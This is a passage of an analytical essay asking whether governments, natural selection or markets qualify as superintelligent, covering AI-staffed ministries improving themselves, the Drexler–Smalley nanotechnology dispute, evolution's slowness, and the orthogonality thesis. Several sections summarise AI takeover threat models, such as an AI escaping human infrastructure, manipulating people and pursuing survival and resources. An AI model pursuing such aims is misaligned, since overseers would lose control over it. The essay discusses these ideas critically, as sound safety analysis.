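If the first reform adds 10 points and each later reform adds r times as much as the one before, an organisation with an r of 0.6 can never gain more than 25 points in total, however many reforms it makes. With an r of 1.2, it gains about 260 points in ten rounds, and each gain is bigger than the last. History suggests that r has usually been below 1 for companies and states, because the easy reforms come first and the same human brains have to find the harder ones.

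AI staff would weaken the critics' reply that an organisation cannot rewrite the minds that do its thinking, because a government could rewrite its AI agents, though not its human officials. A ministry could test two versions of an agent on last year's cases and copy the better one to every desk the same afternoon. It could also build an agent from separate modules and replace only the weakest.

It matters who does the rewriting, though. If the ministry rents its agents from an AI company, most of the improvement happens at the company, and the ministry only gets a better tool. A state that used its own AI staff to design their successors would contain the whole feedback loop.

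The human parts of the government would still slow it down. If a programme needs 30 weeks of analysis and then 70 week-long approvals, one after another, AI staff who did the analysis instantly would cut the total from 100 weeks to 70. To go much faster, the government would have to let AI agents give the approvals too, which would remove many of the people who could stop a mistake. If it did this everywhere, it might become superintelligent, but mainly because AI was doing its thinking.

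Writers disagree about how much AI will change institutions. The 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology* criticises authors who expect advanced AI to remove the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. It warns that such visions are more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action. Other researchers argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language, writing and institutions, came from new ways for minds to work together rather than from better individual brains. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, which would make an organisation of people and AI agents a likely place for the next leap. We could test both views by checking whether each round of improvement in a ministry with AI staff is easier than the last.

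The verdicts below are for a present-day government whose staff are mostly human.

| Property | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about any subject | Has it, because its members do | Governments employ experts in most fields |
| Work that splits into parts | Far above any individual | The Manhattan Project and Apollo, though both used enormous resources |
| Work that does not split | About as good as its best member, and often worse | Yudkowsky's Go example, which is a thought experiment |
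| Speed | Slower than its own members | Grace's observation, and the time that long chains of approvals take |
| Epistemic efficiency | Fails | Cost estimates for public projects that are usually too low |
| Instrumental efficiency | Fails | Outsiders can often think of better ways to reach a government's own goals |
| Strategies no human could foresee | Lacks it, but can surprise people by keeping secrets | The public could follow an account of the atomic bomb within days of its first use |
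| Improving its own thinking | Does so slowly, with no explosion so far | Benthall's examples, and the limits of human brains; AI staff could change this verdict |

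## Whether to require the ability to design nanotechnology

Instead of scoring a government on eight separate properties, a judge could ask for one impressive feat. The commenter who began the LessWrong exchange did this by objecting that a government cannot design nanotechnology. But the word "nanotechnology" covers both work that governments have funded for a quarter of a century and technology that nobody has yet built.

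### Drexler's assembler

The engineer Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous in the 1980s. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "molecular assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules exactly where a designer wanted them and let them bond. Chemists normally mix huge numbers of molecules and rely on them to collide. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares this to shaking a bag of Lego bricks until some lock together.

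In letters published in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), Drexler describes a desktop "nanofactory". Its smallest devices would join molecules, larger ones would assemble the results, conveyors would move the parts, and computers would control the work. It could also make another nanofactory. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the kind of technology Drexler describes would allow microscopic factories that double in number every hour. If the raw materials lasted, one factory would become more than a billion in 30 hours.

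The American government uses the word much more broadly. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) defines nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter at sizes between about 1 and 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. This covers computer chips, anti-fog coatings for space helmets and handheld salmonella detectors. By 2003 Drexler had started to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. The commenter must mean nanotechnology in Drexler's sense, because governments and many makers of paint and sunscreen met the official definition long ago.

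### The dispute over whether assemblers are possible

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought Drexler's assembler could not exist. He argued that a machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

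Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that do much of the chemistry in living cells, also work without fingers.

Smalley then argued that the comparison with living cells counted against Drexler, because enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. A machine that worked without water, he wrote, would need chemistry nobody knew. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its machinery would bring the right molecules together at the right angle and keep the others apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually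 not the one you want. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Smalley was right to ask which reactions would work, and Drexler mostly referred him to a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). But Smalley went too far in treating the lack of a working plan as a sign that the idea was impossible. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review requested by Congress, was more careful. Its committee could not reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could perform, their speed or their error rates. It knew of no experiments that would settle the matter and recommended experimental research. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, was fairly pleased that the full review described the theory as "visionary engineering analysis", as it reported in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

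The error rate matters a great deal because a complicated machine has many parts. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ steps succeed}) = (1-\varepsilon)^N$$

One of Drexler's designs is a gear of about 3,500 atoms. If a machine placed the atoms one by one and made one mistake in a thousand, only about 3% of its gears would be perfect. With one mistake in a million, more than 99% of the gears would be perfect, but only 37% of devices with a million atoms would be. Drexler expected error rates as low as those of computer switches, and designs with enough spare parts to survive a few failures. Nobody has run the experiments that would show whether he was right.

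A few researchers did try to take the first step. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a review by a computational physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group hoped to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. One of its papers simulated a tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The atoms bonded to the surface easily but stayed bonded to the tool. The reviewer compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip pulled the atoms off again four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip did so every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which the reviewer finds hard to believe.

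Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham was the only team in the collaboration that did experiments. They spent ten months on diamond and got just a few blurry images of its surface. Without a clear image, they couldn't have told whether they had placed an atom correctly. They then moved to silicon, where they managed to flip a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

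This is good evidence that diamond is hard to work with, but one team working for ten months can't show what is possible. The reviewer puts the chance that a diamond-based nanofactory could work at 10% or less, and a commenter puts it at about 80%. But if any material is allowed, both put the chance that a self-copying machine more impressive than existing life is possible at about 95% or more. Both admit that these numbers are guesses.

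If Drexler's machine is physically impossible, a definition that requires designing it is useless, because nothing could meet it, however well it thought. A broader requirement that accepted any self-copying machine with molecular parts would avoid this problem. If Anyone Builds It points out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Smalley never denied that molecular machines could copy themselves in water, since living things do it. But this test would be much easier to pass than one that required a dry factory able to make almost anything, and a team that designed a new kind of living cell might pass it.

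### Why writers on AI use this example

Drexler's assembler entered the AI debate largely through Yudkowsky. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a system with enough cognitive power could soon stop depending on human infrastructure. He says he usually illustrates this claim with nanotechnology because researchers have analysed in some detail what it could do at a minimum.

If Anyone Builds It, which supplements a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence should be able to design better machines than cells. Natural selection works through small changes that each have to be useful immediately, so it misses many designs that an engineer could reach. Life also builds mostly with proteins, whose shape depends on weak forces, although much stronger materials exist. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could design such machines fairly quickly, because the task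 seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They add that this guess is not critical to their argument, and that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology were possible.

*AGI Ruin* lists other abilities that would make an AI dangerous, such as building something smarter than itself or manipulating people as if they were machinery. So Yudkowsky treats nanotechnology as one example among several. Someone who says that an entity is not superintelligent unless it can design nanotechnology makes a stronger claim than he does.

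There is still a good case for the stronger claim. A judge could argue for years about whether a government exceeds humans in "virtually all domains of interest", but would find it much harder to dispute that a machine has built a copy of itself on a laboratory bench. This test excludes present governments because no human group has built such a machine, whereas Bostrom's collective threshold excludes them only because it includes the word "current".

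The test is also closely tied to why people worry about superintelligence. A government needs farmers, electricians and soldiers, and loses its power if they all stop obeying. An entity with self-copying factories might not need anybody. Drexler thought the technology so powerful that failing to develop it would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

Finally, the requirement would be hard to meet by trial and error. Natural selection produced biological nanotechnology that way, but it had billions of years. *AGI Ruin* notes that it would be impractical to train an AI through a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology. The AI would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a problem unlike any it had practised on, which is close to what people mean by general intelligence.

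### Whether governments have tried

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that any government had tried described the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) as a source of small grants. This is partly wrong. The National Research Council explains that the NNI coordinates the work of federal agencies, which fund the research, and gives out no research money itself.

Total funding is also large. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the agencies spent about $2.2 billion on nanotechnology in 2024, and the President requested $1.45 billion for 2026. That request brings the total since 2001 to nearly $47 billion, which is more than the Manhattan Project cost in today's money.

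But the commenter is right that most of this money had other purposes. The Council's report gives 28 examples of small companies' work that agencies funded in 2023. They include lightweight coatings that block electromagnetic interference, greenhouse glass that improves crop yields and nanoparticles that help to treat pancreatic cancer. None of them is an assembler or an obvious part of one. Each agency also sets its own nanotechnology budget to suit its mission. Drexler wrote in 2003 that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could never achieve molecular manufacturing, because the parts have to work together and somebody has to design the whole system. The NNI does coordinate agencies, but mainly so that they can share facilities and avoid duplicating work, rather than to have thousands of engineers build a single machine.

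The $47 billion is therefore very weak evidence about whether a government *could* design an assembler, because it was spent on other work.

The history may still count against the government in another way. A 2004 New Atlantis article sympathetic to Drexler reported that politicians in Washington had his molecular manufacturing in mind when they discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, while the industry's own aims were closer to stain-resistant trousers. If that is true, legislators meant to fund molecular manufacturing and their own agencies funded something else, a mismatch that an efficient agent would have noticed. However, one magazine's account of what legislators were thinking is weak evidence, and some of them may have been happy with better materials.

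Governments may also no longer be able to run a crash programme. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* describes a former belief that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if Americans had had credible fears in 2001 that al-Qaeda was researching it. Reading about the Manhattan Project and watching how the world responded to COVID changed the writer's mind. On this view, Drexler's forecast failed partly because he assumed that at least one government could still do what the United States did in the 1940s and 1960s.

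So we don't yet know whether a government could design nanotechnology if it tried. Finding out would take a serious attempt, but partial results would be informative long before the end. If several well-funded teams learned to place atoms reliably within five years, the sceptics should reconsider. If a hundred teams got no further than Moriarty's did, it would be reasonable to conclude that this government could not do it.

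### What AI design tools do to the test

Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a computer the size of a planet. In *AGI Ruin*, he says he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He is right that the critics underestimated what was possible. But AlphaFold 2 is also a reason not to define superintelligence by a single feat, because it largely solved a problem that people doubted even a superintelligence could solve, and it can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday.

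A specialised program might one day design an assembler in the same way. It would pass a test based only on that feat, although it would be no more generally intelligent than Deep Blue. The argument about trial and error makes this less likely, but does not rule it out. AlphaFold 2 could learn from well over 100,000 proteins whose shapes scientists had worked out, whereas there are no working assemblers to learn from. A program might instead learn from simulations, if they were accurate enough.

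AI programs such as AlphaFold predict the shapes of existing proteins, and others now design new ones. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised both AlphaFold and protein design by computer. Chemists have made other molecular machines without AI. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* mentions a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and puts it down elsewhere, a DNA robot that targeted tumours in mice, and "nanocars" that can reach 300 nanometres an hour, or less than 3 millimetres a year. Each of these machines does one job, and none can copy itself or build whatever its designer asks for.

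A government that uses such tools already passes a test that requires designing any new molecular machine, but so does a good university laboratory. Neither could yet design Drexler's nanofactory, which needs thousands of parts that work together, whereas a single protein is roughly equivalent to one part. If AI eventually designed the whole machine, much of the credit might belong to the software rather than the government.

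The tools also make it more important whether designing an assembler is mostly thinking or mostly laboratory work. If it is mostly thinking, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, then success is good evidence of intelligence. If it is mostly laboratory work, success may only show that the candidate had many laboratories and plenty of time. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* predicts that experiments will be the bottleneck even for a very advanced AI, because accurate simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. A commenter replied that a million superintelligences could direct human workers or build an automated laboratory within a year or two.

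The reviewer was writing when AI mostly helped with coding and paperwork. The estimate that nanofactories are at least 60 years away assumed that research would continue at the same rate. AI has improved enormously since then, so the estimate deserves little weight now. The point about experiments holds up better, because even a brilliant designer has to wait for a sample to cool.

A test tied to one feat can also go out of date. In 1995, Drexler's rough estimate for the arrival of molecular nanotechnology was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. If they had been right, engineering students might now be designing assemblers as coursework. Their universities would then count as superintelligences under a 1999 law that defined a superintelligence as anything able to design an assembler.

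### A requirement or a sign

These problems depend on whether the test is a necessary condition for superintelligence or only a sufficient sign of it. A necessary condition rules out anything that cannot design nanotechnology. If the test is only a sufficient sign, anything that passes is superintelligent, but something that fails may still qualify in another way. The commenter who used the test to exclude governments needs it to be a necessary condition. Yudkowsky's use of the example fits a sufficient sign better, since he and Soares say their argument would still hold without it.

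| Objection | As a necessary condition | As a sufficient sign |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate has never tried | It may be excluded unfairly | Nothing follows from its not having succeeded |
| Assemblers are impossible | Nothing can ever qualify | The sign never appears, and we use other evidence |
| A narrow tool designs one | No harm, since the tool must meet the other conditions too | The tool counts as superintelligent |
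| Ordinary engineers learn to do it | The condition becomes too easy to exclude much | Ordinary engineers count as superintelligent |

The weaker use removes the objections about untested ability and physical impossibility. It makes the objections about narrow tools and the passage of time more serious, because passing the test is now enough to qualify. We can deal with these two by requiring the candidate to design the assembler through abilities that it also uses in many other fields, and to do so before ordinary teams of human engineers can.

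Even then, it is better to treat the feat as evidence than as proof, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong the evidence is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result if superintelligent})}{P(\text{result if not})}$$

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that some candidate is superintelligent. Suppose also that a superintelligence that seriously tried to design nanotechnology would succeed half the time, and that anything less would succeed 1% of the time. The 50% figure is close to one commenter's guess about what a million superintelligences could do in a few years.

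| What happens | Chance that the candidate is superintelligent |
|---|---|
| It makes a serious attempt and succeeds | 85% |
| It makes a serious attempt and fails | 5% |
| It never tries | 10%, as before |
| It succeeds, but design tools would let 25% of lesser candidates succeed too | 18% |

On these numbers, a strict requirement would wrongly reject half of all superintelligences that tried to design nanotechnology. Success would be strong evidence of superintelligence today, but much weaker evidence once good design tools were common. If a government has never made a serious attempt, the test provides no evidence either way. Anyone who wants to show that governments are not superintelligent will have to rely on tasks governments have tried, such as estimating what a bridge will cost.

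## Checking the definition against natural selection

The LessWrong commenter who objected to the nanotechnology test pointed out that natural selection would pass it. Spelled out, the argument goes as follows.

1. Something is superintelligent if, and only if, it can produce self-copying machines with nanoscale parts.
2. Living cells copy themselves, and their parts are nanoscale. A ribosome, which assembles proteins, is about 25 nanometres across.
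3. Natural selection produced living cells.
4. Natural selection is therefore superintelligent.
5. No human group has produced such a machine, so no human group is superintelligent.

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common. It has no brain and no plans, and hardly anyone wants a definition that ranks it above every human institution. But this is an objection only to a definition whose sole requirement is designing nanotechnology. If there are other requirements, selection can meet this one and still fail the others. We therefore have to find suitable ones to add, unless we can show that selection never designed nanotechnology.

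### Whether selection made the first self-copier

Natural selection cannot begin until something makes copies. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning, 2024) quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Without copying there are no offspring, so the first self-copier must have come from chemistry and luck.

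A recent experiment suggests that the origin of life may not have needed as much luck as biologists thought. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can both store information and speed up reactions. Earlier RNA molecules that could copy other RNA were usually 150 to 300 units long, too long to form easily by chance. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, started with about 12 trillion short random sequences and repeatedly kept the ones that were best at joining RNA together. After 18 rounds and some trimming, they had a molecule of only 45 units, named QT45. It can make its complementary strand, a kind of negative, and then make a new QT45 from that strand. Both reactions are slow, yielding about 0.2% after 72 days. The two strands also tend to stick together and stop working, so QT45 can't yet copy itself over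 and over. UKRI's *Scientists’ chemical breakthrough sheds light on origins of life* notes that a molecule this small could plausibly have appeared spontaneously.

If life began with something like QT45, selection did not produce self-copying. But even the simplest bacteria have genomes hundreds of thousands of units long, and selection explains most of the difference. Engineers also start from things that already work. If we don't credit selection with the cell because it started from a simpler copier, we also shouldn't credit an AI with an assembler it designed after studying bacteria. So the objection narrows the third step but doesn't defeat the argument.

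QT45 also weakens the claim that human groups are nowhere close. The researchers chose the goal and designed the procedure, but none of them worked out the sequence. They used selection as a tool, as another laboratory might use design software.

### How selection works, and how slowly

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky argues that evolution is simple enough for us to calculate how inefficient it is. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 3% more children than everybody else. It starts in one individual, who may die childless through bad luck, so even a helpful mutation usually disappears. Two standard approximations describe what happens:

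$$P(\text{mutation spreads to everyone}) = 2s$$

$$\text{generations needed if it does} = \frac{2\ln(N)}{s}$$

- s is the advantage. Carriers have 1 + s times as many children as non-carriers, so here s is 0.03.
- N is the number of individuals in the population.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly as N grows.

The mutation has a 6% chance of spreading. It would take 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000, and only slightly longer, 875 generations, in a population of 500,000. For 768 generations, that is about 19,000 years in animals with a generation of 25 years and 16 days in bacteria that divide every half hour.

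We also have to count the time lost to mutations that die out. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million units of DNA, a particular mutation appears about once every 100 generations. Each time, it has a 6% chance of spreading, so a successful one takes nearly 1,700 generations on average to appear, and then about 920 more to spread. One 3% improvement therefore takes roughly 2,600 generations.

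Natural selection has a much harder time producing designs whose parts depend on one another. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have gene A. While only 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05%, so B has a 0.1% chance of spreading. Once everybody has A, the chance is 10%. So A normally has to spread first, because of some benefit it gives by itself. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because they can make one part with the next one in mind.

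Natural selection has had billions of years and enormous populations, so its results can still be better than ours. Yudkowsky grants that humans cannot build a self-copying system the size of a butterfly. But the biologists he relies on say evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times.

### The case that evolution learns

Some researchers think this picture leaves out something important. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats evolution as a restricted form of learning from examples. In this model, an ideal rule specifies how an organism should respond to each situation, and the organism's genes contain the rule it actually follows. Mutations change the actual rule slightly, and selection keeps the changes that bring it closer to the ideal on average.

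Suppose one cell should make a certain protein only when substances A and B are both present, while another should make it when exactly one of them is present. All four combinations of A and B are equally common.

| The cell's actual rule | Share of cases it gets right if the ideal is "both present" | Share of cases it gets right if the ideal is "exactly one present" |
|---|---|---|
| Always make the protein | 25% | 50% |
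| Make it if A is present | 75% | 50% |
| The ideal rule | 100% | 100% |

If the ideal rule is to respond when both substances are present, each step towards it helps, so selection can find it gradually. If the ideal is to respond when exactly one is present, a half-right rule is no better than a useless one, though with only two substances a lucky mutation might produce the right rule anyway. But the right response could depend on whether an odd number of substances from some unknown set is present. With 100 substances there are 2^100 possible sets, and a rule that gets the set wrong by one substance gives the right response only half the time.

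Valiant showed that "both present" rules can evolve with realistic resources in his model, at least when all combinations are equally common. Evolving the odd-number rules would require either the population or the number of generations to grow exponentially with the number of substances. An ordinary learning program can work out these rules by comparing individual cases, but selection can't, because it depends only on an organism's overall success and not on which of its responses were wrong. So the theory supports the claim that evolution learns, but also identifies problems that other learners can solve and evolution can't. Valiant thinks evolution reaches complicated designs in stages, each useful by itself and available as a building block for the next.

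*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) goes further, arguing that evolution may acquire knowledge from past experience and use it to direct later adaptation, which would help explain why its products look so intelligent. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) argues that selection changes how genes interact, much as training changes the connections in a neural network. Because a trained network can handle cases that were not in its training data, the paper suggests that selection may also prepare organisms for environments they have never met, contrary to the conventional view.

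*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea in simulations. Its imaginary insects had four features, such as forewings and a tail, and each feature had two useful forms. Eight combinations made up a family of ideal insects. The researchers exposed a population to environments that favoured three of these in turn, then checked which bodies the evolved genes tended to produce. Under some conditions, the genes tended to produce only those three. When the environment was noisy, or when connections between genes reduced fitness, they also tended to produce members of the family that selection had never favoured.

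In a statement from the University of Southampton, Watson said that natural selection is "sufficient to produce significant features of intelligent problem-solving". The main criticism is that something other than selection may be doing the learning. *Natural Induction* describes networks whose connections slowly give way under strain. Such a network gets better at settling into good arrangements if it is repeatedly disturbed, although nothing in it reproduces. The paper suggests that where selection acts on a network of interacting genes, it might be more correct to credit the network's dynamics than selection. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) adds that selection may sometimes only preserve adaptations that this other process produced. *Simplification, innateness, and the absorption of meaning from context* (2016) also links evolution to learning, but holds that the link requires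 mutations that are not accidental.

The simulations are good evidence that evolution can generalise, but they provide little evidence about how often it does so in nature, because the researchers built a simple structure into the family of insects. "Learning" can also be defined too broadly. Schoenmakers and colleagues discuss a theory that uses the word for any accumulation of information about the environment, and its proponents think it could apply to the whole history of the universe. Learning in that sense is far too common to be a sign of intelligence. But evolution may also learn in a stricter sense, so a definition should not try to exclude selection just by requiring the ability to learn.

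### Conditions that would exclude selection

Foresight is the clearest difference between natural selection and human institutions. The Manhattan Project built uranium plants while other people were still working out how to make a bomb, and the plants would have been nearly worthless without one. Even Kouvaris and colleagues accept that selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that have not yet arrived. A useless part may survive by chance, but not because a later part will need it. A condition worded as "able to make something useless now because a later plan needs it" would therefore exclude selection, while "able to prepare for new environments" might not. Governments and research teams easily meet the stricter condition, but so does a family that buys a cot before the baby is born, so meeting it is very weak evidence of how intelligent they are.

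Whether a speed requirement excludes governments depends on the standard. If a candidate only has to design complicated new things faster than natural selection does, natural selection fails and nearly every human group passes. If it has to think at least as fast as a capable person, governments also fail, because they are slower than their own members. A small research team might come close, but its members still need time to explain things to one another.

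Requiring resource efficiency causes a similar problem. The 3% improvement that took 2,600 generations in a population of a million used about 2.6 billion lives. This figure overstates the lives used for that one improvement, since selection can act on many other genes in the same organisms at the same time. A limit low enough to exclude this might still allow Apollo, which used about 1.6 million years of work. But a limit set at what the best individual would need would also exclude most large government projects and allow only unusually lean teams. Legg and Hutter would reject any limit on resources.

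It is less clear whether natural selection has breadth, since it has produced eyes, immune systems, venom and brains. But producing the brains that planned Apollo is a different task from planning Apollo, just as programming Deep Blue is a different task from playing chess, so selection should not be credited with everything humans have done. Selection also cannot take on a task such as proving a theorem or planning flood barriers. A breeder or a laboratory can direct it towards a chosen trait, but they have to turn the task into a contest between organisms first. If breadth means taking on many unfamiliar kinds of task, selection fails and governments pass. If it means beating the best humans in virtually every field, both fail, and so does every human group so far.

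Requiring a single mind seems like the simplest solution. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky points out that there are as many evolutions as there are reproducing populations. Fox evolution makes foxes better at catching rabbits, while rabbit evolution makes rabbits better at escaping. Requiring a single consistent direction would therefore exclude natural selection as a whole, but not the evolution of foxes alone, which *Thou Art Godshatter* describes as devoted purely to genetic fitness. To exclude that too, the definition must require a mind.

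The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that only minds can "select for" a trait, and concluded that Darwin's theory was wrong. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009) sets out his argument and criticises it. The conclusion does not follow, because long necks can spread among giraffes by helping them reach leaves, without any mind choosing them. Fodor's premise would still exclude natural selection from a definition that required a mind. But requiring a mind also reopens the dispute about group agents. If List is right, a well-organised government might qualify, but if Spiegel or Moen is right, no government or research team does, however well it performs.

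| Condition | Natural selection | Governments | The best human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes things useless now for a later plan | Fails | Pass | Pass |
| Designs complicated new things faster than selection | Fails | Pass | Pass |
| Thinks as fast as a capable person | Fails | Fail | Mostly fail |
| Uses no more resources than the best individual would need | Fails | Mostly fail | A few pass |
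| Takes on many unfamiliar kinds of task | Fails | Pass | Many pass |
| Beats the best humans in virtually every field | Fails | Fail | Fail |
| Is a single mind | Fails | Depends on whether group minds exist | Depends on whether group minds exist |

A definition meant to exclude only natural selection should require foresight and the ability to take on unfamiliar tasks. Adding a requirement of human-level speed or a strict limit on resources would also exclude governments, but that needs a justification other than the example of natural selection.

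The counterexample also does little to show that governments are superintelligent. The commenter was right that the ability to design nanotechnology is a bad definition on its own. But if the definition also requires foresight, natural selection fails because it has none, and today's governments still have not shown that they can design nanotechnology.

### Markets

Markets also produce things that nobody planned as a whole. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes evolution as optimizing for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for winning elections. He thinks the comparison with superintelligent AI is useful but misleading if taken too far. He points out that stars work much like fusion power plants, but nobody concludes from this that we will never build the power plants.

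He points out that stars work in much the same way as fusion power plants, but nobody concludes from this that we will never build the power plants.

Markets spread good ideas much faster than natural selection does. If a business earns 20% a year for an obvious reason, investors fund it and rivals copy it. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* compares a gene to a Henry Ford who has to sell one car, buy parts for 1.01 cars, sell those, and continue until he is making a million. At that rate he would need nearly 1,400 rounds. Competition between firms may not be natural selection in the strict sense. Schoenmakers and colleagues report the criticism that it is unclear how firms reproduce or share a common descent as organisms do.

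The foresight condition does not clearly exclude markets, because the people in them have foresight. An investor may pay for a mine years before anyone builds the factory that will need its copper. Markets also come closer than governments to epistemic efficiency, but only for things that people trade. A market produces no judgements about anything else unless someone pays a participant to make them. The single-mind condition excludes markets more firmly than it excludes governments. A cabinet can notice that two of its policies conflict and drop one, but in a market one investor can bet that a company will grow while another bets that it will fail, and nobody has to reconcile the two.

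## Keeping danger and human values apart from intelligence

Foresight, speed and breadth are abilities, but the commenter who began the LessWrong exchange also gave a reason that concerns values: governments are not superintelligent because they consist of humans, who value human things. If this is a good reason, a government could fail to qualify because of its values, however intelligent it is.

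### Why goals don't measure ability

The standard objection is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. The two are "orthogonal" in the sense that neither determines the other. An extremely intelligent AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

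Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The thesis would be false if intelligence also included wanting sensible things. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at planning.

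Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. None of this supports the commenter's argument, since a government is complex enough to hold goals of every kind.

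Suppose two governments have equally good staff, files and computers, but one wants to eradicate malaria and the other wants to conquer its neighbours. If they forecast and plan equally well, they should get the same score on any fair test of intelligence. If a coup then gave the first government the second one's goals, we would have good reason to fear it more, but not to raise its score. The commenter's reason is therefore about how dangerous governments are.

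The thesis still allows some predictions about an agent's behaviour. Bostrom notes that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would want some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with nearly any goal. He calls this instrumental convergence.

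### Whether a definition may include danger

Someone who works on AI safety could reply that "superintelligence" is meant to identify things we should worry about. "Poison" is a useful word even though it groups substances by the harm they do rather than by their chemistry. If human values make governments less worrying, a definition for safety work might reasonably exclude governments.

This is a fair reply, but such a definition would have awkward results. An AI that outdid every human at medicine, engineering and law, and wanted exactly what we want, would not be a superintelligence, and "safe superintelligence" would be a contradiction in terms. If somebody then changed the AI's goal, it would become a superintelligence without getting better at anything. The claim that superintelligence is dangerous would also be true by definition, so we could learn nothing from it about the machines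 that companies are trying to build.

A better way to take danger into account is to use it to set a threshold of ability. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls an AI "advanced" if it has the kinds of ability that would make its niceness start to matter. Whether a system meets that threshold depends only on its ability. Laws on explosives can work similarly. Legislators may require a licence above a certain quantity because that much could bring down a building, but an inspector can apply the rule by weighing the explosive, without judging the owner's character.

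### Arguing from the label

People who compare institutions to superintelligent machines are often arguing about danger, and they usually discuss companies. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang, a science fiction writer, thinks this story convinces technologists because their own companies pursue growth just as single-mindedly. He says that the AI lacks "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea, and that companies lack it too because capitalism doesn't reward the people in charge for using theirs. He concludes that fears of superintelligent AI reflect technologists' attitudes rather than a real threat, and that we should worry more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

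Chiang expects a superintelligent AI to realise that endless strawberry fields are in nobody's interest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI might realise this and plant them anyway, because it wants strawberries and doesn't care about anyone's interests. Chiang's own description of companies makes this easier to believe. Alexander observes in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that everyone at Facebook knows that users value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

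In a talk the same month, Stross (2017), also a science fiction writer, called companies "very old, very slow AIs". Whatever a company sells, it needs revenue to survive, so all companies pursue money, a case of instrumental convergence. Stross's main example is the car industry and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. Regulation has made cars much safer, but Stross points out that regulators often come from the industries they oversee, and that new rules can arrive too late. In 2017 he saw little sign that human-like AI was coming, but he thought existing checks on companies would work even worse against true AIs, which would change too fast for the law to keep up.

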